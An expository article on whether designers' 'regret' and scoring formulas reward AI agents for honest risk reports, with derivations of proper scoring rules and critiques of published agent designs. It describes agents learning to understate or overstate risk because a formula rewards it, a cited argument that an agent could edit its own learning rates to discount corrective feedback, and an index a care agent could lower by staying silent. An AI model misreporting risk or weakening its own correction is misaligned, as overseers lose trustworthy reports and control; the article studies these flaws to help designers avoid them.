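# Do Handmade Regret Signals Reward AI Agents for Honest Risk Reports?

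## Risk reports, regret signals and honest incentives

Some AI agents state how risky an action is before they take it, and afterwards receive a score that compares the statement with what happened. Designers often write the scoring formula themselves, sometimes under the name "regret". A *regret signal* is any number that a system computes from the stated risk and the outcome, and feeds back to the agent or to whatever controls the agent. Some formulas give the best expected score to an agent that states the probability it believes, but others give it to an agent that overstates or understates that probability, and a designer can easily write such a formula without noticing.

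Suppose a coding agent is about to migrate a database, which means moving its data into a new structure. The agent estimates a 10% chance that the migration will lose data. This estimate is its *belief*, $p = 0.1$, the probability it would state if it had no reason to state a different one. The probability it does state is its *risk report*, $r$, which can differ from $p$. The *outcome*, $y$, is 1 if the migration loses data and 0 if it does not.

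Suppose the designer gives the agent a penalty equal to the distance between report and outcome, $|r - y|$. An agent that believes a migration has a one in ten chance of losing data can then lower its expected penalty by reporting no risk. If it honestly reports 0.1, its penalty is 0.9 when data is lost and 0.1 otherwise, so its expected penalty is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If it reports 0, its penalty is 1 when data is lost and 0 otherwise, so its expected penalty is only 0.10. Reporting a risk below the belief because the signal rewards it is *deflation*, and reporting one above the belief for the same reason is *inflation*. The agent doesn't need to work any of this out, because training that reinforces whatever scored well will tend to push its reports in the direction the signal rewards.

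### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians have a name for formulas without this defect. Write $S(r, y)$ for the penalty on report $r$ when the outcome is $y$. An agent with belief $p$ then expects to pay

$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a penalty-based scoring rule as *proper* if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, $r = p$. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The condition has to hold for every possible belief. A penalty of $(r - 0.1)^2$ would make 0.1 the best report for the agent above, but also for every other agent, whatever they believed. Strictness matters because a formula that gives all reports the same penalty is proper but gives agents no reason to be honest.

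The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*, which replaces the distance with its square, $(r - y)^2$. For the coding agent, a report of 0.1 now costs $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$ on average, and a report of 0 still costs 0.10. A little algebra shows that no other report does better either:

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about the outcome and doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The second is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise. With $p = 0.1$, the expected penalty is $0.09 + (r - 0.1)^2$, which is smallest when $r = 0.1$.

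Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies this rule to a working agent. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, plays text games and shops in a simulated online store. At each step it writes its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole episode will succeed. When the episode ends, every step earns a reward of one minus the squared difference between that confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the result. This version of the Brier score uses confidence of success, where the coding agent above reports risk of harm, and gives a reward instead of a penalty. Neither change affects which report is best. A 90% confidence of success is equivalent to a 10% risk report, so an agent that overstates its confidence understates its risk. From here on, every report is a probability of harm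 and every score is a penalty, with smaller being better, unless the text says otherwise.

The other classic rule is the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The penalty is $-\ln r$ if the harm occurs and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it does not. This rule is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident wrong reports much more heavily. The table gives the expected penalties for an agent that believes the probability of harm is 0.1.

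| Report | Distance | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.3 | 0.340 | 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Under the Brier score, an agent that believes a risk is 10% but reports 1% raises its expected penalty by less than 0.01, which is a weak incentive for honesty if small risks are the ones that matter. The log score penalizes the same lie much more heavily, but its penalty has no upper limit, so one harm after a report of exactly zero would outweigh any number of good reports. The blog Decision Science News raises this as a practical problem for laboratory experiments, where a participant could owe an infinite sum, and mentions the fix Winkler adopted in 1971, which was to treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when imposing the penalty. With that floor, the largest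 possible penalty is about 6.9, and reports of 0 and 0.0005 receive the same penalty when harm occurs.

The problem first arose in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their verification score than to analyse the weather, and so fell into "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's score added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and was twice the modern figure. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the idea of properness clearly, in a 1956 paper. In a later letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the paper's set-up, in which someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and needs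 a payoff rule that makes him tell his actual probabilities. The letter adds that Gleason had found an error in the paper affecting the case of two possible weathers, and that McCarthy had lost interest before understanding it. Harm or no harm is also a two-outcome case, but Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous characterisation that includes such cases. Their work refines a result by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1971 paper treated scoring rules as a general way to elicit probabilities from anyone, including weathermen, doctors and geologists. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the last section of Savage's paper, traces Savage's paper to at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

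### Three meanings of "regret"

These papers score stated probabilities without using the word "regret", which comes from elsewhere and has other meanings.

Regret is a feeling in ordinary speech and in psychology, but economists also use it as a term in a formula. The Loomes–Sugden model adds to the utility of a choice an amount for regret or rejoicing over the alternative. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) applies the model to vaccination, where anticipated regret is a more reliable predictor of whether people get vaccinated than perceived risk, and experienced regret shapes what they do next time. Engineers have borrowed the ideas of anticipated and experienced regret. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes path-planning software that measures its past poor choices and its predicted errors, and uses both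 measures to set how quickly it stops trying random moves. Naming a variable after an emotion is not evidence that the software feels it.

In decision theory, regret (here called *decision regret*) is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the action that would have been best given the outcome. Suppose a backup before the migration takes one hour and fully protects against data loss, while losing data without a backup sets the work back twenty hours. An agent that skips the backup and loses the data has a decision regret of 19 hours. If it makes the backup and the migration goes well, its regret is 1 hour, because the backup turned out to be unnecessary. If the agent believes there is a 0.1 probability that the migration will lose data, its expected regret is 1.9 hours for skipping the backup and 0.9 hours for making it.

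*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits such an expected regret into two parts. One is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action given its own belief. Here that is 1 hour, because skipping the backup loses 2 hours on average and making it takes 1. The remaining 0.9 hours is what the agent would gain by knowing the outcome in advance, and even a perfectly sensible agent has this regret. An agent can therefore receive a large regret signal after a decision that was right when it was made.

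Online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing losses, uses a cumulative version of regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best single fixed decision in hindsight, and describes it as how "sorry" the decision-maker is not to have followed that decision. A learner counts as "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds even in the worst case, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero or below it. In each round, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models the history of past losses and asked for the next decision. The models' regret often grew slowly, though GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Park and colleagues did not ask the models for a probability of harm, and the regret calculation does not use one. The backup example also leaves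 out the report $r$, although the belief $p$ enters the expectation. Decision regret can be a sound basis for scoring reports only if a rule links the report to the action.

Agent designers also use "regret" loosely for whatever after-the-fact error score they have built, and the distance penalty on the coding agent could easily be given that name. Some scores are even further from regret. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, define "cognitive regret" as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, and ask designers to work through such comparisons in workshops before deployment. But the index their system computes while running doesn't make this comparison. It multiplies a term that grows with the number of prompts the agent has sent by a weighted sum of the user's response delay, refusals and abandonments, then divides by a "trust buffer"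 that shrinks as the index accumulates. In their example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5. After five prompts, with the buffer at 0.6, the index is about 0.56, just below the 0.6 at which protective measures begin. The index may be a reasonable gauge of an irritated or unresponsive user, but it includes no risk report, so it cannot reward or punish honesty about risk.

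### Honesty, calibration and accuracy

Under a proper score, an agent expects to do best, judged by its own beliefs, when it reports the probability it believes. Such a report is honest even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the coding agent believes each migration has a 10% chance of losing data, but 30% of migrations do. If it reports 10%, its reports are honest but badly *calibrated*. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so harm should follow 20% of the reports of 20% risk, for example. If the agent still believed 10% but reported 30% to please a nervous supervisor, its reports would match the observed frequency but be dishonest.

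Brier's paper contains an early case of poor calibration. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, but the table doesn't show whether the forecaster believed the probabilities he gave.

Researchers usually summarize a language model's calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the reports into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency of harm. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

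Risk reports can have an ECE of zero and still help nobody. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19. They were more *accurate*, meaning that the individual forecasts came closer to the outcomes, which is what an average Brier score measures. The constant forecasts lack sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's term for how concentrated forecasts are. For a yes-or-no event, sharp forecasts lie near 0 or 1. An agent that reports the same risk for a spelling fix as for a migration may be calibrated over the year, but its reports cannot help anyone decide which of the two to check.

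Forecasts can also be useful despite scoring badly. Savage imagined an expert who always gives a very small probability to the event that occurs, and only to that event. This "perfect fool" would have terrible calibration and a terrible Brier score, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and find them as useful as an omniscient adviser's.

Honesty is the hardest of these properties to check because there is no record of an agent's beliefs to compare with its reports. Savage thought it "by no means easy" even for people to find out their own probabilities, with vagueness a major obstacle, and it is at least as hard for a language model. When Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, meaning that its stated confidences moved closer to the observed frequencies. The rewards combined the Brier score, or a reweighted version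 of it, with a second term that affected how the confidences spread. The fall in ECE does not show whether the untrained agent had been misreporting a sound belief or faithfully reporting a bad one.

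## Writing down what a scheme scores and what responds to the score

Descriptions of homemade formulas often omit two facts a designer needs to tell whether a formula rewards honest risk reports: the exact penalty for each possible report, both when harm occurs and when it does not, and what the system does with that penalty. The use matters because a formula can be a terrible training reward and still work well when a program uses it to correct a stored estimate.

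### The two penalty curves

An outcome is either harm or no harm, so any formula that uses only the report and the outcome comes down to two curves. $L_1(r)$ is the penalty for reporting $r$ if harm occurs, and $L_0(r)$ is the penalty if it does not. The expected penalty for an agent with belief $p$ is then

$$p\,L_1(r) + (1-p)\,L_0(r).$$

Published formulas rarely come in this form. *SEVA* (2026) describes an agent that verifies fact attributions and states a confidence $\gamma$ in each verdict. The agent earns $0.15\gamma$ if the verdict is right and loses $0.10\gamma$ if it is wrong. If a wrong verdict counts as the harm, $\gamma$ is replaced with $1-r$, and rewards are written as negative penalties, the two curves are $L_1(r) = 0.10(1-r)$ and $L_0(r) = -0.15(1-r)$. *SEVA* justifies the unequal weights on the grounds that a confident error does more harm in safety-critical use than a confident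 correct answer does good, yet the formula gives the larger weight to the correct answer. The paper also attributes to this term a bias towards negative verdicts that remained after training.

The curves have to include every term that depends on $r$, which may mean more than the main scoring rule. Hathidara's reward, for example, adds a "spread" term to the Brier score to keep confidences away from 0 and 1. In the simplest version the term is $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the agent's stated confidence of success. Its value is the same whether the task succeeds or fails, so it belongs in both curves.

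| Scheme | If harm occurs, $L_1(r)$ | If no harm occurs, $L_0(r)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $1-r$ | $r$ |
| Brier score | $(1-r)^2$ | $r^2$ |
| Log score | $-\ln r$ | $-\ln(1-r)$ |
| *SEVA*, confidence term | $0.10(1-r)$ | $-0.15(1-r)$ |
| Hathidara, Brier score with spread term | $(1-r)^2 - 0.4r(1-r)$ | $r^2 - 0.4r(1-r)$ |

The spread term changes the best report from $p$ to $(p + 0.2)/1.4$, so the total score is not strictly proper, even though the Brier score is. An agent that believes the risk of failure is 10% does best by reporting about 21%, and one that believes it is 90% does best by reporting about 79%.

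Hathidara's results on live household tasks fit this calculation. About 95% of the test steps belonged to episodes that failed, so an agent with well-calibrated beliefs that maximized this reward would have reported an average risk of about 0.82. The trained agent's average was 0.84. Two other versions of the reward replaced the spread term with one that favours reports far from the average report across a group of attempts at the same task. Agents trained on those versions reported an average risk of about 0.92, and their expected calibration error was about 0.05 instead of 0.12. The spread term may not explain the whole difference, since reports averaged 0.53 before training and may not have settled by the time it stopped.

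The replacement term adds the other attempts' reports to the list, because an agent's score depends on them. If the agent omits its confidence or writes it in the wrong format, Hathidara's program enters 0.5 and withholds a bonus of 0.2, so the designer should compare what the agent loses by not reporting with what it loses by reporting honestly. If a high report can also stop the agent from acting, the list should include whatever the agent gains by acting.

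### Rewards and updates

After writing down the curves, the designer has to identify what responds to the score. Training can use it as a reward or penalty, and an outside controller can use it to adjust an estimate or a threshold. A program can write it into notes that the agent reads before its next task, and a developer can use it to decide which agents to keep.

The signed error, $y - r$, shows how much this matters. As a penalty it has the curves $L_1(r) = 1 - r$ and $L_0(r) = -r$, so the expected penalty is $p - r$. Whatever the agent believes, its best report is 1. But suppose a controller keeps its own estimate of the risk that a database migration loses data, and after each migration changes the estimate according to

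$$r \leftarrow r + \eta(y - r).$$

Here $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. In this and the following updates, $p$ is the actual frequency of harm instead of an agent's belief, because the controller isn't choosing $r$ to earn a better score. The estimate changes by $\eta(p - r)$ on average, so it tends to move toward $p$ and settles around it.

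The estimate keeps fluctuating if the learning rate stays fixed. With $p = 0.1$ and independent outcomes, its standard deviation is about 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, the estimate takes much longer to react when the risk changes.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses this kind of update to model how a player learns which of nine locations are safe from a predator. After each visit, the model compares the location's estimated safety with whether the predator attacked, and moves the estimate by a fraction of the error. The fraction shrinks with the square root of the number of encounters, which damps fluctuations in the estimate. The error also shifts the estimates for other locations, with smaller shifts for more distant ones. The signed error is harmless here because the player gets no reward for making it small.

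Small changes to the update rule can change where the estimate settles. Suppose the controller uses only the sign of the error, raising its estimate by a fixed step after every harm and lowering it by the same step otherwise. If harm follows 10% of migrations, the estimate falls nine times for each time it rises and ends near 0. This rule settles at the median outcome, which is 0 when harm follows less than half of migrations and 1 when it follows more than half.

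Designers may also want a controller to react more strongly to harm than to its absence. Let the learning rate be $a$ after harm and $b$ after no harm. The average upward movement is then $ap(1-r)$ and the average downward movement is $b(1-p)r$. These balance at

$$r = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 3b$, the estimate settles at $0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25$, so a controller three times as sensitive to bad news treats a 10% risk as a 25% risk. Anyone who knows the ratio can correct for it, because the rule multiplies the odds of harm by $a/b$, here raising them from 1:9 to 1:3. Unequal weights in a penalty on an agent's reports need a separate analysis, because training can change those reports in response to the penalty.

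An agent might change the learning rates its designer set. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent able to modify how it learns could make itself less sensitive to corrective feedback, or change how it assigns credit so that corrective evidence counts for less, while continuing to perform well. In the update above, cutting both learning rates equally would only slow the estimate's approach to $p$. Cutting only the rate used after harm, to a tenth of the other, would make the estimate of a 10% risk settle at about 1%. Wang and colleagues' argument is mostly theoretical, supported by a small synthetic study, but it gives designers a reason to recheck the update rule after an agent has been able to edit it.

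### When training or selection changes the score

Training software often transforms a reward before using it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common setup where a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence in both cases. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

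The division can remove the Brier score's incentive for honest reports. Suppose the actual risk is 0.3, and a group has two responses that share the same outcome and differ only in their risk reports, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for the report of 0.1 and 0.21 for the report of 0.3, so the honest report is better on average. But after the division, the response with the lower penalty always gets the same positive score and the other gets the negative of that score, however much the penalties differ. The report of 0.1 has the lower penalty whenever no harm occurs, which is 70% of the time. Training will therefore favour 0.1, for the same reason that the sign-only update drifted to 0.

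This example is simplified. When responses to the same question have different outcomes, as they often do, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation is harder to work out. Hathidara's online training subtracts the group averages without dividing, which preserves the size of each difference.

Selection among agents can also favour dishonest reports, even under a strictly proper score. Suppose two agents assess the same migrations, 10% of which lose data, and a developer keeps the agent with the lower total Brier penalty. One agent reports 0.1 every time and the other reports 0. After a single migration, the agent that reports 0 wins with 90% probability. The honest agent wins if more than one migration in twenty loses data, which has about a 94% chance of happening over 100 migrations. Honest reports get the lowest Brier penalty on average, but a developer who replaces agents after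 a handful of tasks is mostly selecting for luck, which favours agents that report no risk when harm is rare.

### Designs that give a formula

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, use a model's predictions to weight its training examples. Before the result is known, they ask the model to predict whether its action will succeed, with success, failure or uncertain as the possible answers. If the model predicts success and fails, or predicts failure and succeeds, they multiply the ordinary training loss for that attempt by $1 + \alpha$. By default $\alpha$ is 1, so a wrongly predicted attempt counts double.

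This formula is complete, but it strengthens whatever update the training method was already making based on the action, rather than penalizing the prediction. The predictions change only because they come from the same parameters as the actions. If a designer instead penalized the mismatch and exempted uncertain answers, the model could avoid every penalty by always answering "uncertain".

On science questions, the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures fell from 73% to 24% over training at the default setting. Without the method's extra weighting, it fell from 75% to 34%, and a control with random weighting ended at 33%. The advantage was smaller on tool-use tasks, where the final figures were 34% with the method, 41% without it and 36% with random weighting. These results are encouraging for a way of finding useful training examples. They provide little evidence about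 honest probabilities, since a model that can only answer success, failure or uncertain can't report the difference between a 1% risk and a 20% risk.

A "mechanical guilt" score, which Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose, adds up an agent's violations of specified norms over time. Each violation counts in proportion to its severity and the importance of the norm. An optional term adds a penalty for uncertainty, equal to a constant times one minus the highest probability that a classifier gives to any category. With two categories, acceptable and unacceptable, and a probability $r$ of unacceptable, the two curves are identical:

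$$L_1(r) = L_0(r) = \rho \min(r, 1-r).$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier trained on this term alone would do best by reporting 0 or 1, and either would score equally well because the formula does not include the outcome.

But Batzorig and colleagues use the term in an outside filter that makes small corrections to the agent's proposed actions, not to train the classifier. Because the classifier is fixed, the filter can lower the penalty only by choosing an action that the classifier judges more confidently. This makes the system more cautious in unclear cases, as intended, but the caution is only as good as the classifier's probabilities.

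Other designs give formulas that contain no probability at all. Properness doesn't apply to them, and the useful question is what behaviour lowers the score. The "cognitive regret" index of Almohammadi and colleagues is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{0.1\,e^{0.15n} \times S}{T}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of recent prompts, $S$ is the weighted sum of the user's reactions and $T$ is the trust buffer. With no prompts and the same $S$ and $T$, the index in the elderly-care example would be 0.26 instead of 0.56. A care agent can therefore lower its regret by keeping quiet, even when a resident has forgotten to take medication.

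In the published design, no training encourages the agent to stay silent. A gate outside the agent reads the index and, when it is high, switches to protective measures or calls a human. The same formula would be dangerous if it were used as a training penalty.

Even as a gate, the index can reach its threshold too late to stop a harmful task. In a test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, Almohammadi and colleagues replaced the user's response delay with hand-set severity weights, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 6 for fraud. If there are no refusals or abandonments, the index crosses the 0.6 threshold at the second tool call in a cybercrime task and at the fifth in a fraud task, so a fraud that takes four calls gets through. The gate hardly helped models that rarely refused harmful requests because, according to Almohammadi and colleagues, those models carried out the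 tasks before the index reached the threshold.

The word "calibration" can be as misleading as "regret". In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), language models propose portfolios and a separate risk layer cuts positions that exceed its limits. Xue's "calibration gap" is the total size of the cuts. If an agent proposes putting 60% of a portfolio into one asset and the risk layer allows 35%, the gap is 0.25. The formula doesn't use a stated probability or what the market did next. An agent can bring the gap to zero by learning the limits or by proposing to hold nothing. *Asymmetric Regret Calibration*, a plan for an experiment not yet run, also scores decisions instead of probabilities. It counts each wrongful approval three times as heavily as a needless referral to a human.

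Xue's system writes a summary of past cuts, rejected orders and other problems into the model's prompt, so the response to the score depends on how the model reads the summary. To test this, Xue gave some models false risk reports, which could make them excessively cautious without the performance benefit that accurate reports sometimes brought. Feedback delivered as text therefore needs accurate text and a model that interprets it sensibly, as well as a sound formula.

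### Designs without a formula

Some proposals describe regret in words but don't specify how to calculate it. One, "artificial remorse", would give an AI system a stored signal that grows whenever the system could have acted more in line with human values. The system would imagine alternative actions, estimate how people would value the results, and prefer actions less likely to increase its remorse. This resembles decision regret because it compares actions rather than scoring a stated risk. The proposal has no equation for how much better an alternative would have been or for how the signal grows, so there are no curves to test.

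*CaliMem* (2026) gets closer to a testable design. Before its agent tries out a policy, it has to predict the policy's score, record the evidence for the prediction, and say what result would count against its reasoning. Afterwards the system calculates the difference between the predicted and observed scores, and the agent rewrites the claims in its memory in ordinary language, with no formula for the changes. *CaliMem* acknowledges that a bad prediction doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a false claim in memory or just variation in the measured result. Two agents with the same error could write quite different notes, and the error doesn't determine whether their next predictions will go up or down.

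*Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety* (Mopgar, 2026) relies even more heavily on notes. After a loss, a language model writes a first-person account of what happened and what it meant, and the program puts the accumulated story into every later prompt. Before each response, the agent also rates its "dread" as low, medium, high or extreme. Mopgar writes "suffering" as a function of loss, meaning, void and irreversibility, but never specifies the function. Mopgar also gives no formula for comparing the dread rating with what happens next.

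One of Mopgar's experiments shows that the wording of notes affects agents' decisions. Three trading agents had the same history, a loss of $8,000 followed by one of $30,000. One read only the figures and numerical penalties, another a plain description of the events, and the third the full emotional narrative. All three refused a high-risk trade. When offered a moderate-risk trade, the agent with the numbers refused, the agent with the plain description took a smaller position, and the agent with the narrative entered the trade. In ten repetitions, the agents with numerical notes refused the moderate-risk trade 90% of the time.

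Mopgar takes this as evidence that numerical penalties produce blanket avoidance. But the penalties in this experiment were text in a prompt, such as "penalty: −0.08", and no training used them as rewards. The experiment compares three kinds of notes, so it can't show how an agent would behave after training on a numerical penalty. It also doesn't establish that entering the moderate trade was right, since Mopgar judged the agents by the intended difficulty of the scenario, not by how such trades turned out.

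Another experiment tested whether dread keeps rising as losses accumulate. The agent, now in a support role, had the same scripted conversation with a mildly distressed teacher at the start and after each of four losses, the last of which was a death. Its average dread, on a scale where low is 0 and medium is 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.75 after the first loss and then stayed there. Mopgar leaves open whether the increase was healthy caution or the start of excessive vigilance. The dread ratings can't settle this without a record of how often conversations like this one end in harm.

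## Testing whether a formula rewards the honest number

A designer can use the two penalty curves to calculate whether the formula rewards honest reports before anyone trains an agent on it. An agent that holds belief $p$ and reports $r$ has an expected penalty of $E(r;p) = p\,L_1(r) + (1-p)\,L_0(r)$. The formula rewards honesty if $r = p$ gives the lowest expected penalty for every belief $p$. Derivatives can settle this when the curves are smooth, and a short program can try every report when they have jumps or flat stretches.

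### The slope at the honest report

Suppose an agent starts from the honest report and considers raising it slightly. Its expected penalty changes at the rate

$$D(p) = p\,L_1'(p) + (1-p)\,L_0'(p),$$

where $L_1'$ and $L_0'$ are the slopes of the two curves. A higher report usually lowers the penalty if harm occurs and raises it if no harm occurs, and $D$ weighs these two effects by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. If $D(p)$ is negative, the agent gains by raising its report, so the formula rewards inflation. If $D(p)$ is positive, the agent gains by lowering its report, so the formula rewards deflation.

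For the Brier score, the slopes are $L_1'(r) = -2(1-r)$ and $L_0'(r) = 2r$. This gives $D(p) = -2p(1-p) + 2(1-p)p = 0$ for every belief $p$.

Now suppose a designer wants to punish large errors more heavily and cubes the distance between report and outcome instead of squaring it. The penalty $|r-y|^3$ has the curves $L_1(r) = (1-r)^3$ and $L_0(r) = r^3$, so

$$D(p) = -3p(1-p)^2 + 3(1-p)p^2 = 3p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

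At $p = 0.1$ this is −0.216, so the agent should report more than 10%. To find how much more, set the slope of $E(r;p)$ to zero and solve for $r$:

$$p(1-r)^2 = (1-p)r^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r}{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the right-hand side is one third and the best report is 0.25. The agent's expected penalty is 0.0738 if it honestly reports 0.1 and 0.0563 if it reports 0.25, about a quarter less. Cubing makes one large error much worse than many small ones, so the agent does better by accepting a somewhat larger penalty on the nine safe migrations to reduce the penalty on the tenth.

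| Belief | $D(p)$, cubic penalty | Best report | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty at best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.029 | 0.09 | 0.0097 | 0.0083 |
| 0.1 | −0.216 | 0.25 | 0.0738 | 0.0563 |
| 0.3 | −0.252 | 0.40 | 0.1218 | 0.1096 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.75 | 0.0738 | 0.0563 |

$D$ is a poor guide to how far the best report is from the belief. At a belief of 1%, $D$ is close to zero, yet the agent does best by overstating the risk ninefold. The designer also has to test many beliefs, because a flawed formula can still reward the honest report at some of them, as the cubic penalty in the table does at 0.5. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that among penalties of the form $|r-y|^k$, only the square is proper.

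### Why a zero slope is not enough

If a programmer gets a sign wrong and uses minus the Brier score as the penalty, $D(p)$ is still zero for every belief, but the honest report now has the highest expected penalty instead of the lowest. An agent that believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting 100%. So when the slope is zero, the honest report may have a higher expected penalty than nearby reports. Even if it has a lower one, a report further away may have a lower one still.

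A second condition rules out these cases. If $D(p) = 0$ for every belief, then rearranging the equation shows that $-L_1'(r)/(1-r)$ and $L_0'(r)/r$ are equal at every report. Call their common value $w(r)$. The slope of the expected penalty at any report, honest or not, is then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial r} = -p(1-r)\,w(r) + (1-p)\,r\,w(r) = (r-p)\,w(r).$$

If $w$ is never negative, the expected penalty cannot rise as the report climbs towards $p$, and cannot fall once the report has passed $p$. No report can then beat the honest one, however far away it is. If $w$ is negative over some range, an agent whose belief lies in that range can do better by moving its report slightly in either direction. So a smooth formula is proper exactly when

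$$-\frac{L_1'(r)}{1-r} = \frac{L_0'(r)}{r} = w(r) \ge 0 \qquad\text{for all } 0 < r < 1,$$

and it is strictly proper if $w$ is positive throughout. Buja and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

The Brier score passes with $w(r) = 2$, and the log score passes with $w(r) = 1/(r(1-r))$. The Brier score with the wrong sign fails because $w(r) = -2$ is negative. The cubic penalty also fails, because its two ratios, $3(1-r)$ and $3r$, are equal only at $r = 0.5$.

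The sign of $w$ matters even at reports far from the agent's belief. For example, $w(r) = r - 0.2$ is negative for reports below 20%. If an agent believes the risk is 30%, $D$ is zero at the honest report, which has a lower expected penalty than nearby reports. But a report of 0 has an even lower expected penalty, 0.02 compared with 0.0245 for the honest report (if each curve starts at zero for a perfect report). A designer who checked only the slope and curvature at 30% would miss this.

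The condition also gives a quick way to reject some formulas. Because $w$ cannot be negative, a proper formula's penalty after harm never rises as the report increases, and its penalty after no harm never falls. The Brier score with Hathidara's spread term fails this check because its penalty after no harm falls as the report rises from 0 to about 14%. A formula can pass the check without being proper, as the distance penalty and the cubic penalty do.

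Designers of rewards for language models often start from two functions of confidence, $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. For smooth rewards of this kind, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove the same condition in the form

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0.$$

This is the condition above with $r = 1-c$ and rewards in place of penalties, so a designer can apply it without converting anything. *SEVA*'s confidence rewards fail this condition because the two ratios are equal only at a confidence of 40%.

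### Savage's curve and Schervish's thresholds

Two other descriptions of proper scores help explain where the condition comes from. Savage's starts with a fixed report $r$ and a varying belief $p$. The penalties $L_1(r)$ and $L_0(r)$ are then constants, so the expected penalty, plotted against $p$, is a straight line from $L_0(r)$ at $p = 0$ to $L_1(r)$ at $p = 1$. Each report has its own line, and an agent with belief $p$ minimizes its expected penalty by choosing the report whose line is lowest at $p$.

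The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, meaning that it is shaped like an arch or is straight. A formula is proper if the line for each report $r$ touches this lower edge at $p = r$. Let $H(p)$ be the expected penalty for an honest agent with belief $p$. In a smooth proper formula, each report's line is the tangent to $H$ at that report, and the height of the tangent at each end gives the two penalties:

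$$L_1(r) = H(r) + (1-r)\,H'(r), \qquad L_0(r) = H(r) - r\,H'(r).$$

For the Brier score, $H(p) = p(1-p)$. At a report of 0.3, the arch has height 0.21 and slope 0.4. The tangent there reaches $0.21 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.49$ at $p = 1$, which is the Brier penalty for reporting 0.3 when harm occurs. At $p = 0$ it reaches 0.09, the penalty when no harm occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper scores. The gap between the tangent and the arch is the average extra penalty for a dishonest report. If an agent believes 10% but reports 30%, the gap at $p = 0.1$ is $0.13 - 0.09 = 0.04$.

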